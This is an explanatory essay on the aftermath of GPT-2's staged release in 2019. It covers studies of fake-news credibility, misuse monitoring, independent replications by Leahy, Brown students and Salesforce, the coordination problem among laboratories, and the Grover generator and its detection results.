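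If these scores are a good guide to risk, the August decision to release the 774M model was the more important one, and OpenAI made it before the automated experiment. It may not have had the hand-picked results for that model either. The *Appendix* dates the survey behind those results to 10 August in a table, but to 9 September, after the model's release, in the description of the method. The reader study that OpenAI cited in August was on the 355M model.

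There are some reasons to be cautious about the flat result among the largest models. With about 200 readers per model, the experiment could have missed a small real difference. In the hand-picked comparison, the generated stories already scored about as well as the Times, and a fake article is unlikely to score much higher than a real one. A better model might still have been more useful in ways the survey did not measure, such as staying coherent over a longer text or following instructions more closely.

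Kreps and McCain also did not test the 124M model. OpenAI's February decision rested on the difference between that model and the full one, so the experiments cannot show how much the public gained from the first three months of withholding. They show only that most of the measured improvement came before the step to the full model.

### Credible text and changed minds

A story can be believable without changing anyone's mind. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested this with a more divisive subject, immigration. They took articles about migrants from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News, gave the full GPT-2 the first sentence of each, and had it write new versions. Some readers saw the original article, while others saw GPT-2's version, with or without a warning that it might contain false or machine-written material.

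People found a story more credible when it matched their politics, even though the page didn't name the outlet. But none of the stories changed their views on immigration. Kreps and colleagues wrote that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation", at least on the subjects they had studied.

This result weakens the most alarming fear about GPT-2, that one convincing fake article could move public opinion. It does less to rule out other harms. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain argued that a propagandist was more likely to imitate fringe sites such as InfoWars than the Times. They thought Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election, was trying to harden existing opinions. A flood of machine-written text might also make people stop following the news altogether. A survey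 in which each person reads only one article cannot measure either effect.

The Cornell researchers did not work for OpenAI, though their co-author Miles Brundage did. Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds, but the researchers depended on OpenAI for early access, given under a non-disclosure agreement. Their results were not especially convenient for the company, since the first experiment had shown that people could make credible fake news with a model that OpenAI had already released.

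### Training GPT-2 on extremist text

Cornell's experiments used GPT-2 as OpenAI had trained it. To study what an extremist group could do by training it further, researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned versions of the model on four collections of text, representing white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI reported in November that the resulting models could write new propaganda for each ideology.

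Fine-tuning builds a point of view into the model's weights, so the user no longer has to prompt for it each time. Once a developer has published a model, it can't refuse to let someone fine-tune it. A laboratory that offers its model only through its own service can at least monitor what customers do with it.

Middlebury's result proved that the misuse was possible. The researchers were extremism experts working with OpenAI's permission, and they did not need to build an audience or avoid the police. An extremist group would have to do both, and it would also have to want the text. Such groups already have members who write propaganda for free, so a machine that writes more of it helps them only if they don't have enough. The study did not test whether they do.

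The Middlebury researchers also tested detection programs on the synthetic propaganda. The programs were not accurate on individual texts, but they could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a text generator.

### Who might misuse it

To look for misuse outside the laboratory, Solaiman and colleagues divided the people who might attempt it into three tiers.

- *People with little skill or money.* They may have an ideological motive or may only be curious. The report's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users fed it offensive phrases until it began to post offensive messages of its own, and Microsoft took it down.
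- *People with moderate programming skills and some resources.* They could build a working product, such as a tool that fills websites with spam or a program that posts fake comments on social media.
- *Advanced persistent threats.* This is a term from computer security for skilled, well-funded groups that pursue a goal over a long time, often on behalf of a government.

OpenAI monitored the kinds of public online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, mostly for spam and phishing, which require many messages because very few succeed. It did not find anyone sharing malicious code or running a large operation. Only a few people had explicit plans, and those who discussed misuse seemed to understand little about machine learning. Follow-up monitoring found no sign that they could do what they had discussed.

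Programmers had built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, and had shared the code openly. The bots had harmless uses, but a malicious group could have adapted them. Solaiman and colleagues thought that turning such a bot into a complete tool for abuse would take time, and that the immediate risk was minimal.

Talk of misuse had declined by the May release. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the February announcement had prompted this talk. If so, OpenAI's warning had drawn the interest of some of the people the company was worried about. The harm seems to have been small, because those people lacked the skill to do much. The timing fits this explanation, but the talk could also have declined because some of them tried the 124M model, the only version they could download in those months, and were disappointed.

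### How much the lack of evidence proves

Forum monitoring is best at finding people who discuss their plans in public, so it covers the first tier fairly well and the second in part. Solaiman and colleagues thought the third tier, the hardest to observe, also had the most resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2. They said OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering such groups, and that governments and specialised companies were better placed to do it. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The search was therefore weakest for the actors that worried people most, including a foreign government interfering in an election, which Jeremy Howard had feared in February.

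A second difficulty is that generated text carries no label. If a spammer had used GPT-2 to write product reviews in the summer of 2019, the only evidence might have been the reviews themselves. OpenAI did not consider its own detection program accurate enough to rely on by itself, so nobody could reliably search the web for GPT-2's output. A lack of evidence counts more against misuse that would have been easy to see. A public tool for harassment, passed around on forums, would probably have come to light, but a quiet commercial or state operation might well not have. OpenAI acknowledged that it "cannot be aware of all threats".

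Before November, the public could download only the smaller versions, and the 774M one had been available for less than three months, so the monitoring also could not show directly what people would do with the full model. It was still informative, because Cornell researchers had shown that the 355M version could produce credible stories if somebody picked out the good ones. A group that badly wanted machine-written news in 2019 could have started in May. No such group turned up, which suggests that demand was low, at least among people OpenAI could see. It also suggests that a shortage of text was not holding back disinformation campaigns at the time, much as Richard Socher had argued in February.

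The same evidence makes it hard to credit the delay with preventing harm. If no one was seen misusing the models already released, there is little reason to think the same people would have misused a slightly better one. A defender of the decision can reply that the full model might have attracted different users, or that the wait was valuable for research. MIT Technology Review found outside opinion divided on the wait's value for research. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had got researchers to debate publication. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built his own version of GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

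Finally, OpenAI was judging its own decision. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark helped write both the February announcement and the report that assessed its results. The outside partners from Cornell and Middlebury also co-wrote the report. The report described the forum monitoring in general terms, without listing the forums or saying how many discussions were found, so readers could not check how thorough the monitoring had been.

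It is unclear which way this would have biased them. Evidence of misuse would have supported the warning in February, while a lack of it supported the releases that followed. OpenAI could have presented either result as a success for caution, because it had never said in advance what finding would show that withholding the model had been unnecessary. OpenAI did at least disclose several unwelcome facts in its reports, including the credible stories from a model it had already published and the groups its monitoring could not detect.

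## The students and companies that rebuilt GPT-2

Withholding the full GPT-2 model could delay its misuse only until somebody else published an equivalent. Two master's students at Brown University published one on 22 August 2019, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and two and a half months before OpenAI released the full model. A student in Munich had already trained a model of the same size and decided not to publish it. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model.

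### Connor Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never worked with a model of GPT-2's type. His technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes a project that took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May 2019. OpenAI had published code for the network's structure, and Leahy later called this code "basically 80% of what you need". He wrote the training code and collected his own text from pages that Reddit users had linked to.

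The hard part was getting enough computing power. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud programme gave researchers free use of TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks. The TPUs Leahy first received had too little memory for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff emailed to ask what he thought of the hardware. When he told them that he was trying to build GPT-2 and would have needed a full pod (a large group of linked TPUs), they gave him one.

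Leahy trained the model for about a week, with interruptions, on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He estimated the computing was worth around $43,000. He spent €600 to €800 of his own money preparing the data and testing the code.

On 6 June, Leahy (2019) announced the model in a long essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, and he invited readers to try. He had already put a smaller model online, though it was still slightly larger than the 355M version, the largest OpenAI had released by then.

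### Why Leahy changed his mind

Leahy distrusted authority and had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of corporate greed. He also thought that technology like GPT-2 might push people to deal better with misinformation, much as Hugh Zhang had argued in February. He enjoyed the idea of building something forbidden, too. "OpenAI made GPT-2 a myth," he said in a later interview, and he thought that made it "much cooler" to copy.

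Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published the essay. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark and two of the GPT-2 researchers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. Clark went into more detail about possible misuse than OpenAI's announcement had, and mentioned Russia's disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. The call left Leahy more worried about the harms and with a better opinion of OpenAI, but he still intended to release his model.

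He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm, but he was concerned about later, much more powerful systems, whose developers would need time to make them safe. He thought that if researchers punished a laboratory for being cautious about GPT-2, other laboratories would learn to hurry.

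This argument persuaded Leahy immediately. He did not want to become well known for breaking a norm of caution just as it was forming. He described the existing norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and felt that he had been part of the problem. On 13 June, a week after his first essay, he announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the model private.

Leahy was technically capable and heard OpenAI's argument about misuse directly from the people who made it, but he was not convinced. His other conversation persuaded him of the case for setting a norm, even though he still agreed with most of his first essay.

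### How good his copy was

By the time Leahy announced his decision, he also knew that the copy was poor. In a follow-up post, *Addendum*, he gave the copy's perplexity on three tests, calculated with OpenAI's help. Lower perplexity is better.

| Test | GPT-2, full version | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (long passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
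| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On LAMBADA, the copy did worse than the record of 99 that GPT-2 had beaten. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the 124M version, which anyone could download. He had let some of his test data mix with the training data, so his earlier measurements had been misleading. The samples he published came from a version of the model about halfway through its training.

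Leahy believed he had found the faults and they were easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, the lead developer of Grover, another model similar to GPT-2, agreed that Leahy had got nearly everything right. Zellers thought Leahy mainly needed more data and could have succeeded with more money and time.

A matching parameter count is therefore weak evidence that a copy is as good as the original. Leahy had the published description, most of the code and at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his model was still far worse. His result only slightly weakens the claim that anyone could rebuild GPT-2 from the paper, because he was a beginner working alone and seems to have come close.

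It also makes his restraint weaker evidence of a new norm, because he withheld a weak model rather than a dangerous one. Leahy disclosed the failure himself, though some readers suspected that his change of heart saved him embarrassment. He wrote that the failure had at first made him more inclined to publish, since most of the safety concerns no longer applied. He called his decision "mostly symbolic", a sign of good faith for when somebody succeeded. He also thought that someone could train a better model from his for less than the cost of starting again.

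### The Brown University copy

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen succeeded ten weeks later. They had wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI did not give them access. Gokaslan disagreed with OpenAI's secrecy and copied the model "to prove a point", according to *AI's Robin Hood* (Brook, 2025), a profile of him in Brown's alumni magazine.

Gokaslan and Cohen explained their reasoning in *OpenGPT-2*, a post they wrote with two other Brown researchers, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex. *OpenGPT-2* argued that OpenAI's strategy could work only if such models were difficult to rebuild and required specialised knowledge. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had rebuilt one, so many other people could too. They also believed that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one was a reasonable first step against misuse.

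They built the model by changing the published code for Grover so that the network would learn to predict text as GPT-2 does. They kept most of Grover's training settings. Following OpenAI's description of its data, they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes. They removed Wikipedia, near-duplicates, pages in other languages and documents shorter than 128 tokens. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, because OpenAI had never published the details. They tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and got no answer.

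The post put the cost of training the model at about $50,000. Jeremy Howard had estimated the same amount in February for renting the hardware, not counting trial and error. That was the market price of the computing, which Google had given the students for free, as it had for Leahy. An earlier version of the post said $500,000. One reader replied that "you can too" was true only of people with half a million dollars to spare, and the students soon removed the number.

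Both figures are right, but they measure different costs. The students had trained ten models with various changes, and the first was the best, so most of the $500,000 went to models they did not need. Gokaslan thought that someone who already knew what to do, and could wait more than a month, might train one for under $10,000. But someone building the model for the first time would not know which attempts to skip. A real attacker would have spent an amount between the two figures, unless they copied the students' settings.

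Gokaslan and colleagues reported that their model had "similar perplexities" to GPT-2 on most tests. Its scores were generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's and better than the 774M version's. The Cornell experiments had shown no clear difference in how credible readers considered the two versions' text, so the Brown model could probably have produced fake news about as well as either.

Their sample text was less impressive. They gave the model the opening of an essay arguing that recycling is bad for the world, the same subject as the essay that David Luan had praised in February. The model began by calling recycling a waste of time and money, moved on to plastic in the oceans, and ended by urging people to sort their rubbish and join a recycling network. Because it argued both sides, the text would have made poor propaganda for either, though a single sample is weak evidence of the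 model's average output.

AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, treats the Brown copy as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. This is partly right, but the students worked from Grover's training code, which was not public until late May, so their success in August does not show that the job was as easy in February. They also reached the head of Google's programme through someone at their university, which a spammer would have found harder. Gokaslan answered that there were other ways to get computing power, such as through a friend at a start-up with unused credits.

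The data set has stayed in use longer than the model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023.

### Salesforce's CTRL

Salesforce published its model, CTRL, in September 2019. It had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2, and Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* called it the largest publicly released language model. The weights were public from the start, and anyone could download two full-sized versions trained on passages of different lengths. By 19 September Salesforce had also adapted the code to run the model on cheaper chips.

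Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, describe how they made the model easier to steer. Each passage in the training data began with a control code, a label for the kind of text that followed, such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" or "Horror". The model learned to predict each token from the earlier tokens and the code together:

P(s₁, …, sₙ | c) = P(s₁ | c) × P(s₂ | s₁, c) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, c)

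Here c is the control code. A user who typed only "Reviews" and "Rating: 1.0" got an angry product review. Users could also make up a web address containing a date and a subject, and the model would write a page to match. Keskar and colleagues trained the model on 140 gigabytes of text for about two weeks, on 256 cores of a Google TPU pod.

CTRL weakened some researchers' argument that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be of much use to a propagandist. OpenAI had needed to fine-tune GPT-2 to make it write reviews with a given star rating. CTRL, which was available two months before OpenAI published the full GPT-2, could do this without fine-tuning.

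CTRL's developers included Richard Socher, who had told MIT Technology Review in February that nobody needed AI to create fake news. Salesforce justified publishing the model by arguing that other researchers needed it to reproduce the results and work on defences. It consulted the external members of its ethics council and experts at the Partnership on AI. It also used a draft list of questions from the Partnership's project on publication norms, which OpenAI had helped to start. One question was how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story. On the licence page, Salesforce asked people not to use the software for violence, hate or abuses of human rights, but the request had no legal force.

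Salesforce did part of what OpenAI wanted by reviewing the risks before publishing and explaining its reasons, but it reached the opposite conclusion about whether to release the weights.

### How long the decision delayed the technology

OpenAI waited almost nine months to publish the full model, but the public could get a model about as good from others sooner than that. How much sooner depends on what counts as good enough.

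| What became available in 2019 | When | Months after 14 February |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 355M, which could write credible stories if a person picked the best ones | May | 3 |
| The largest Grover model, for people who asked its developers by email | late May | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 774M | 20 August | 6 |
| The Brown copy | 22 August | 6 |
| CTRL | September | 7 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 5 November | almost 9 |

A low estimate of about three months assumes that the attacker wanted fake news stories and was willing to sort good ones from bad, or could talk the Grover team into sharing its model. A high estimate of about seven months assumes that the Brown copy was not quite good enough and that an attacker would have needed CTRL. The best single figure is six months, because the Brown copy and the 774M version came out within two days of each other, and each was close to the full model on the measures available.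 The nine-month figure assumes that nobody could do with CTRL what they would have done with GPT-2.

These estimates all assume that OpenAI would otherwise have published everything on 14 February, following the field's custom. If it would have taken a few months anyway, or kept the largest model private for commercial reasons, the decision caused less delay. The estimates also use perplexity, parameter counts and reader surveys to judge how useful a model is to a criminal, which nobody tested directly.

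Staged release could hinder only people who needed a finished model to download. A government could have trained its own in the spring of 2019 for roughly the price of a new car. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or moderate resources. They also wrote that secrecy could not protect a model OpenAI had already described publicly, because they expected motivated groups to replicate it whatever OpenAI did.

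### Whether the announcement encouraged copying

The announcement encouraged Leahy, who said the mystery around GPT-2 was part of the attraction. The Brown students would have had little reason to build their own model if they could have downloaded OpenAI's. Zellers's team began its own project after finding OpenAI's terms of access too restrictive for its planned research.

Google had its own reasons to help. It was competing with the chip maker NVIDIA, and for a time models like GPT-2 were much easier to train on Google's TPUs than on NVIDIA's chips. Gokaslan called GPT-2 "really good marketing" for Google's hardware. Leahy, the Brown students, Zellers's team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud service. After the attention Leahy received, the programme's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, because they did not want stories about Google handing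 out dangerous computing power.

The publicity had the opposite effect on some companies. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2, and published the code in August but not the weights. An OpenAI staff member said NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad press after the warnings about GPT-2. This account is second-hand and comes from someone with an interest in showing that the warnings worked, but it fits Leahy's impression that the controversy put off established researchers and attracted people like him.

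A full release in February would have made the technology public at least as early as any of this copying could have. The copying matters more if the staged release is compared with keeping GPT-2 private and unannounced. Fewer students would then have tried to rebuild it, though other laboratories were already working on similar models and would probably have published one before long.

### The coordination problem

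Withholding the full GPT-2 model could protect the public only if every other group with a similar model withheld it too. In its August update, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had publicly released a full-size model. OpenAI wrote that "coordination is difficult, but possible," and two days later the Brown students published their model.

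A simple calculation shows why this was likely to happen. Suppose that n groups have the model, and each one has a probability p of publishing it within the next few months. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is:

P(nobody publishes) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If six groups are each 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all six do is about 53%. With twenty such groups, it falls to about 12%. Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the member least worried about the risks decides for everyone.

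Real groups also watch each other, which can help or hurt. Hugging Face, which then made conversational AI, wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. A staff member later said this was partly out of fairness, since the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a model the size of the 355M version. It thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought about the issue.

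These companies were therefore partly responsible for the six-month delay. If Hugging Face had published its larger model in May, the delay might have been half as long. But once one group publishes, the others have less reason to wait. Grover's developers released their largest model in September and cited the other models that were already public. An OpenAI employee said the spread of such models also contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 in November.

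Companies can order their researchers not to publish, and their lawyers and press officers worry about controversy. Universities have much less control over what their staff and students put online. Salesforce still chose to publish, but probably only Google could have stopped Leahy or the Brown students.

OpenAI also had trouble finding out what other laboratories were doing. Before the announcement, it did not know whether or how quickly they would publish similar systems. Over the next nine months, Solaiman and colleagues were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". Laboratories usually keep their results private until the paper comes out, and OpenAI often did not know whom to ask. The figure of more than five groups is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say how large or how good their models were, and Leahy's copy shows that a model of the same size could be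 much weaker.

OpenAI could only argue with people it knew about. Leahy gave it more than three weeks' notice, and because his deadline was public, Shlegeris joined the conversation too. Salesforce did not contact OpenAI's policy team before publishing. Neither did the Brown students, although they had written to OpenAI's researchers with technical questions. We can't know whether a reply would have changed the students' minds, but if OpenAI had replied, it would have learned that a copy was coming.

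### Whether six months was worth having

The best argument for a short delay is that people could download only the weakest version of GPT-2 while interest was highest. Talk of misusing it had declined by the May release. The delay also gave the Cornell researchers, and people working on detection, time to begin their work.

Critics can reply that a delay helps only if defenders make better use of it than attackers do. Most researchers could not use the full model during those months, and some of them spent the time rebuilding it. Detection was also far from ready when the delay ended. OpenAI reported in August that automatic detectors were right about 90 to 95% of the time, but it thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people.

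Delaying the full release further would have become harder each year as training got cheaper. By 2024, anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on a single rented server in an hour and a half (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

The reply works better against the claim that the delay made GPT-2 safe to release than against Shlegeris's argument, which never depended on GPT-2 being dangerous. If the purpose was to practise withholding a model, six months was long enough to learn that several companies would go along with it and that two students with free computing time could end it by rebuilding the model.

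## Grover, a fake-news generator released as a defence

Grover is a language model that writes fake news articles and, after some further training, detects them. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built it in April and May 2019. They shared OpenAI's fear that propagandists would soon use such models but, unlike OpenAI, argued that the way to protect the public was to release the generator.

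### How Grover writes an article

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) borrowed threat modelling from computer security, where defenders work out in advance what an attacker is likely to do. They reasoned that a propagandist would need a story to make a particular claim, and would benefit if it seemed to come from a particular outlet. GPT-2 gave users little control over its text beyond the opening words.

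Grover treats a news article as five fields and models their joint probability:

P(outlet, date, authors, headline, body)

A user fills in some of an article's fields and Grover generates the others. Given the web address of the New York Times, a date and a headline about a link between vaccines and autism, for example, Grover writes the article and makes up an author. It can then replace the headline with one that suits the article better. Grover was trained on real articles with some of the fields removed at random. Salesforce's CTRL used a single label for a similar purpose.

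Grover's training data was 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 outlets. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and the same design as the full GPT-2. Collecting the data cost about $10,000. Training the largest version took two weeks and cost about $25,000.

### What readers made of it

The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate four kinds of article: real news, Grover's versions of the same stories, propaganda from sites such as InfoWars and Natural News, and Grover's versions of the propaganda. They used 100 articles of each kind, and three people rated each article from 1 to 3.

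Readers thought Grover's news was worse than real news, but they found its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda, with average scores of 2.42 and 2.19. In one example, Grover rewrote a Natural News article against adding fluoride to drinking water in the style of the Huffington Post. The score rose from 1.7 to 2.7, even though the new version warned of a "fluoride vaccine".

Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the scores mostly reflect style. Sites like Natural News set a low standard for style. As with Cornell's experiments on GPT-2, the ratings don't show whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

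### Limited access, then full release

In late May, the team published the training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size. It held back only the largest generator, which researchers could request by email. Zellers told Shevlane that he searched Google for each applicant's name, and that an educational email address helped. He would have been happy to publish the largest generator immediately, but some other language researchers thought such models were dangerous and he did not want to annoy them.

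More than 30 research teams received the largest generator this way, while OpenAI had named four partner institutions for GPT-2. On 17 September 2019, once other large models were public, the team let anyone download the generator. In *Grover* (2019), the notes that accompany the code, the developers wrote that they saw "little harm" in this and thought the model was of little use to anyone outside the field.

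The early restrictions could not have stopped a determined attacker. Anyone who could pay for the computing could have used the published code to train an equivalent model, and the Brown University students used that code to replicate GPT-2. Shevlane also asks whether an attacker could have recovered the generator from the public detector, which was adapted from it.

OpenAI and the Grover team ended up handling their largest models in fairly similar ways and published them seven weeks apart. They differed more in how many researchers they gave access to and in whether they saw the delay as protecting the public or as a concession to worried colleagues.

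### The argument for release

Zellers explained his reasons in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He thought Grover could not do much damage yet, because a detector could easily identify its articles and a propagandist would still have to do a lot of the work. A serious attacker could also afford to train a bigger model. He thought the real danger was that such attackers would appear before anyone had studied how to stop them.

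He considered letting researchers use the model through a service that kept the weights private, but expected this either to fail to prevent misuse or to hinder research on defences. He argued that defenders needed the weights themselves because a generator could be turned into the best detector of its own text. If so, a laboratory that withholds a dangerous generator also prevents others from building the best detector of its text.

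### The 92% result

To build the detector, Zellers and colleagues started from a slightly earlier copy of Grover. They trained it on 5,000 real articles and 5,000 written by the largest Grover, then tested it on 8,000 others, half of them real, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. They trained and tested other models in the same way, including BERT, which reads text in both directions and is mainly useful for analysing text.

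| Detector | Approximate size | Accuracy on the largest Grover's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5B | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355M | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340M | 68.0% |
| Grover | 124M | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 67.7% |
| BERT | 110M | 67.2% |

The best-known comparison is between Grover's 92% detection accuracy and the 70% (73% in the paper's abstract) achieved by the best rival detector, which was less than a quarter of Grover's size. Grover led GPT-2 by about 9 points among the mid-sized models and by less than 4 among the smallest. More than half of the 22-point gap came from using a larger detector. The researchers could not test a GPT-2 detector as large as the largest Grover because OpenAI had not released that version.

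Grover did have some advantage at every size, and Zellers and colleagues offered an explanation. To write text, Grover ranks the possible next tokens and keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold p, such as 0.96. It then picks one of those and ignores the rest. This method, called nucleus sampling, prevents a lot of nonsense, but it also leaves a trace. People occasionally choose a word that the model would have ruled out. If they do so as often as the model's probabilities imply, the chance that a person writes n tokens without a single such choice is:

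P(no unlikely token) = pⁿ

For p = 0.96 and 100 tokens, the chance that human writing contains no unlikely tokens is less than 2%. A long article without any is therefore probably machine-written, and Grover is well suited to detecting this because its own probabilities determine which tokens count as unlikely. Without the threshold, the generator's text drifts further from normal writing as it gets longer, which also makes it detectable.

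The researchers used the thresholds that made detection hardest, but they also trained the detector on thousands of articles from the same generator, which made detection easier. When it was trained on only a few of these articles and no other machine-written text, its accuracy was around 50%. Adding articles by the mid-sized Grover raised accuracy to about 78% when the detector had between 16 and 256 examples from the largest Grover.

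Real websites also don't contain equal numbers of human-written and machine-written articles. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector is 92% accurate on both kinds. It would catch 92 of the machine-written articles but also flag 792 written by people.

### OpenAI's results with a different model

Solaiman and colleagues called their results "in part contrary" to Grover's. They built a detector from RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words and is not designed to write text. RoBERTa has a different architecture from GPT-2 and divides text into tokens differently. The larger version they used had 356 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the full GPT-2.

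This detector identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy in tests on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written passages. RoBERTa consistently did better than a GPT-2 model of the same size that OpenAI trained for the same task, which suggests that the generator is not always the best detector.

OpenAI also tried a much simpler detector that compared how often words and pairs of words occurred. When GPT-2 could choose any token, it was right 88% of the time on the smallest version's text but only 74% on the largest version's. When GPT-2 had to choose from the 40 most likely tokens, the detector was right 97% and 93% of the time.

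The full GPT-2 could also detect generated text without extra training, using the probability it assigned to a passage. On text written with the 40-token limit, this method was only 83 to 85% accurate, which was worse than counting words. Accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews but kept the original model as the detector.

The Middlebury researchers also found that Grover's detector caught only a small percentage of their synthetic propaganda, though it almost never mistook human writing for machine text. Detection can still work on fine-tuned models. Solaiman and colleagues cite another study in which Grover reached 97% accuracy on fake Amazon reviews from a fine-tuned GPT-2.

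Short texts were also harder to classify. The RoBERTa detector needed about 70 words to reach 90% accuracy, and many of the comments someone would write to fake public support are shorter than that.

### Whether defenders need the generator's text

RoBERTa did not need GPT-2's weights, but it had to be trained on the right kind of GPT-2 text. OpenAI trained one detector on text that the full model had written with the 40-token limit. On text the same model had written without the limit, the detector was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Detectors trained on text from nucleus sampling were much more reliable across the different settings.

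A detector's accuracy also depended on the size of the model whose text it was trained on. With no limit on the choice of tokens, a detector trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 was 99% accurate on that version's text and 85% accurate on the full model's. A detector trained on text from the 774M version was 97% accurate on the full model's text. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, later found the same pattern more widely. None of their detectors worked on every generator, but those trained on a medium-sized model's text also worked on its larger version.

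Grover provides some evidence that defenders can detect a generator's text without having that generator. Zellers reported that Grover's detector identified news articles by GPT-2 with 96% accuracy without being trained on GPT-2's text. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, that a detector did not have to share the generator's size or training data.

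A laboratory can therefore help defenders a good deal by publishing a large collection of its model's text, as OpenAI did in May 2019. Researchers could use those samples to build a detector for the full GPT-2 almost six months before they could download the model. The samples would be of little use to a propagandist, because he couldn't choose their subjects.

Fixed samples are limited to the settings the laboratory chose, and they can't show what the model would write after fine-tuning. Researchers who study that need the weights or a service that lets them fine-tune the model.

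### Machine-written is not the same as false

Even a perfect detector would have identified only machine-written text, not fake news. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether Grover's own detector could tell true text from false. They had Grover answer questions about CNN stories, and people marked each answer as true or false. After training on such examples, the detector told true answers from false ones 71% of the time. In another test, the researchers changed the meaning of New York Times articles by adding or removing words such as "not". With two changes per article, the detector was right 53% of the time.

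People may write differently when they lie, but a language model writes in much the same style whether the text is truthful or deceptive. As more honest writers use these models, the fact that a machine wrote something becomes a weaker reason to distrust it.

Detection of machine writing has improved greatly. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector from the company Pangram and Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, with at most one false alarm in 9,687 human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram. General-purpose models were less accurate when an AI had only polished or written up a person's ideas. Fine-tuning still makes machine-written text harder for people to recognise, and in *When Detection Fails* (2025) it reduced people's accuracy on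 tweets from 61% to 54%.

### Withholding as the default

The argument for releasing Grover resembles the case for publishing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, agree that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but warn against assuming the same of AI research. Grover illustrates the difference, because attackers could use the generator as soon as they had it, while the detector protected readers only if someone ran it on what they read. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles as YouTube scans videos, with people checking the results, but publishing the model could not make platforms do this. Attackers could also download the detector and discard any article it flagged.

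This is a reason to hold back a generator when nobody has a defence ready to use, but not to hold back everything connected with it. OpenAI built its detector mostly from samples of the model's text, which carried little risk. Training code is riskier because it lets others build the model that the laboratory has withheld. The Grover team checked who received its largest generator but let anyone have the code, which made the checks much less useful.

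A laboratory that wants to limit misuse should therefore consider each part separately, and keep the weights private only if that gives defenders time they can use. If defenders need the weights, sharing them with researchers makes more sense than withholding them from everyone. Someone still has to decide which researchers qualify. Zellers disliked making those rules alone and suggested that reviewers vote on whether a model's weights should become public.

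## Release practices after GPT-2

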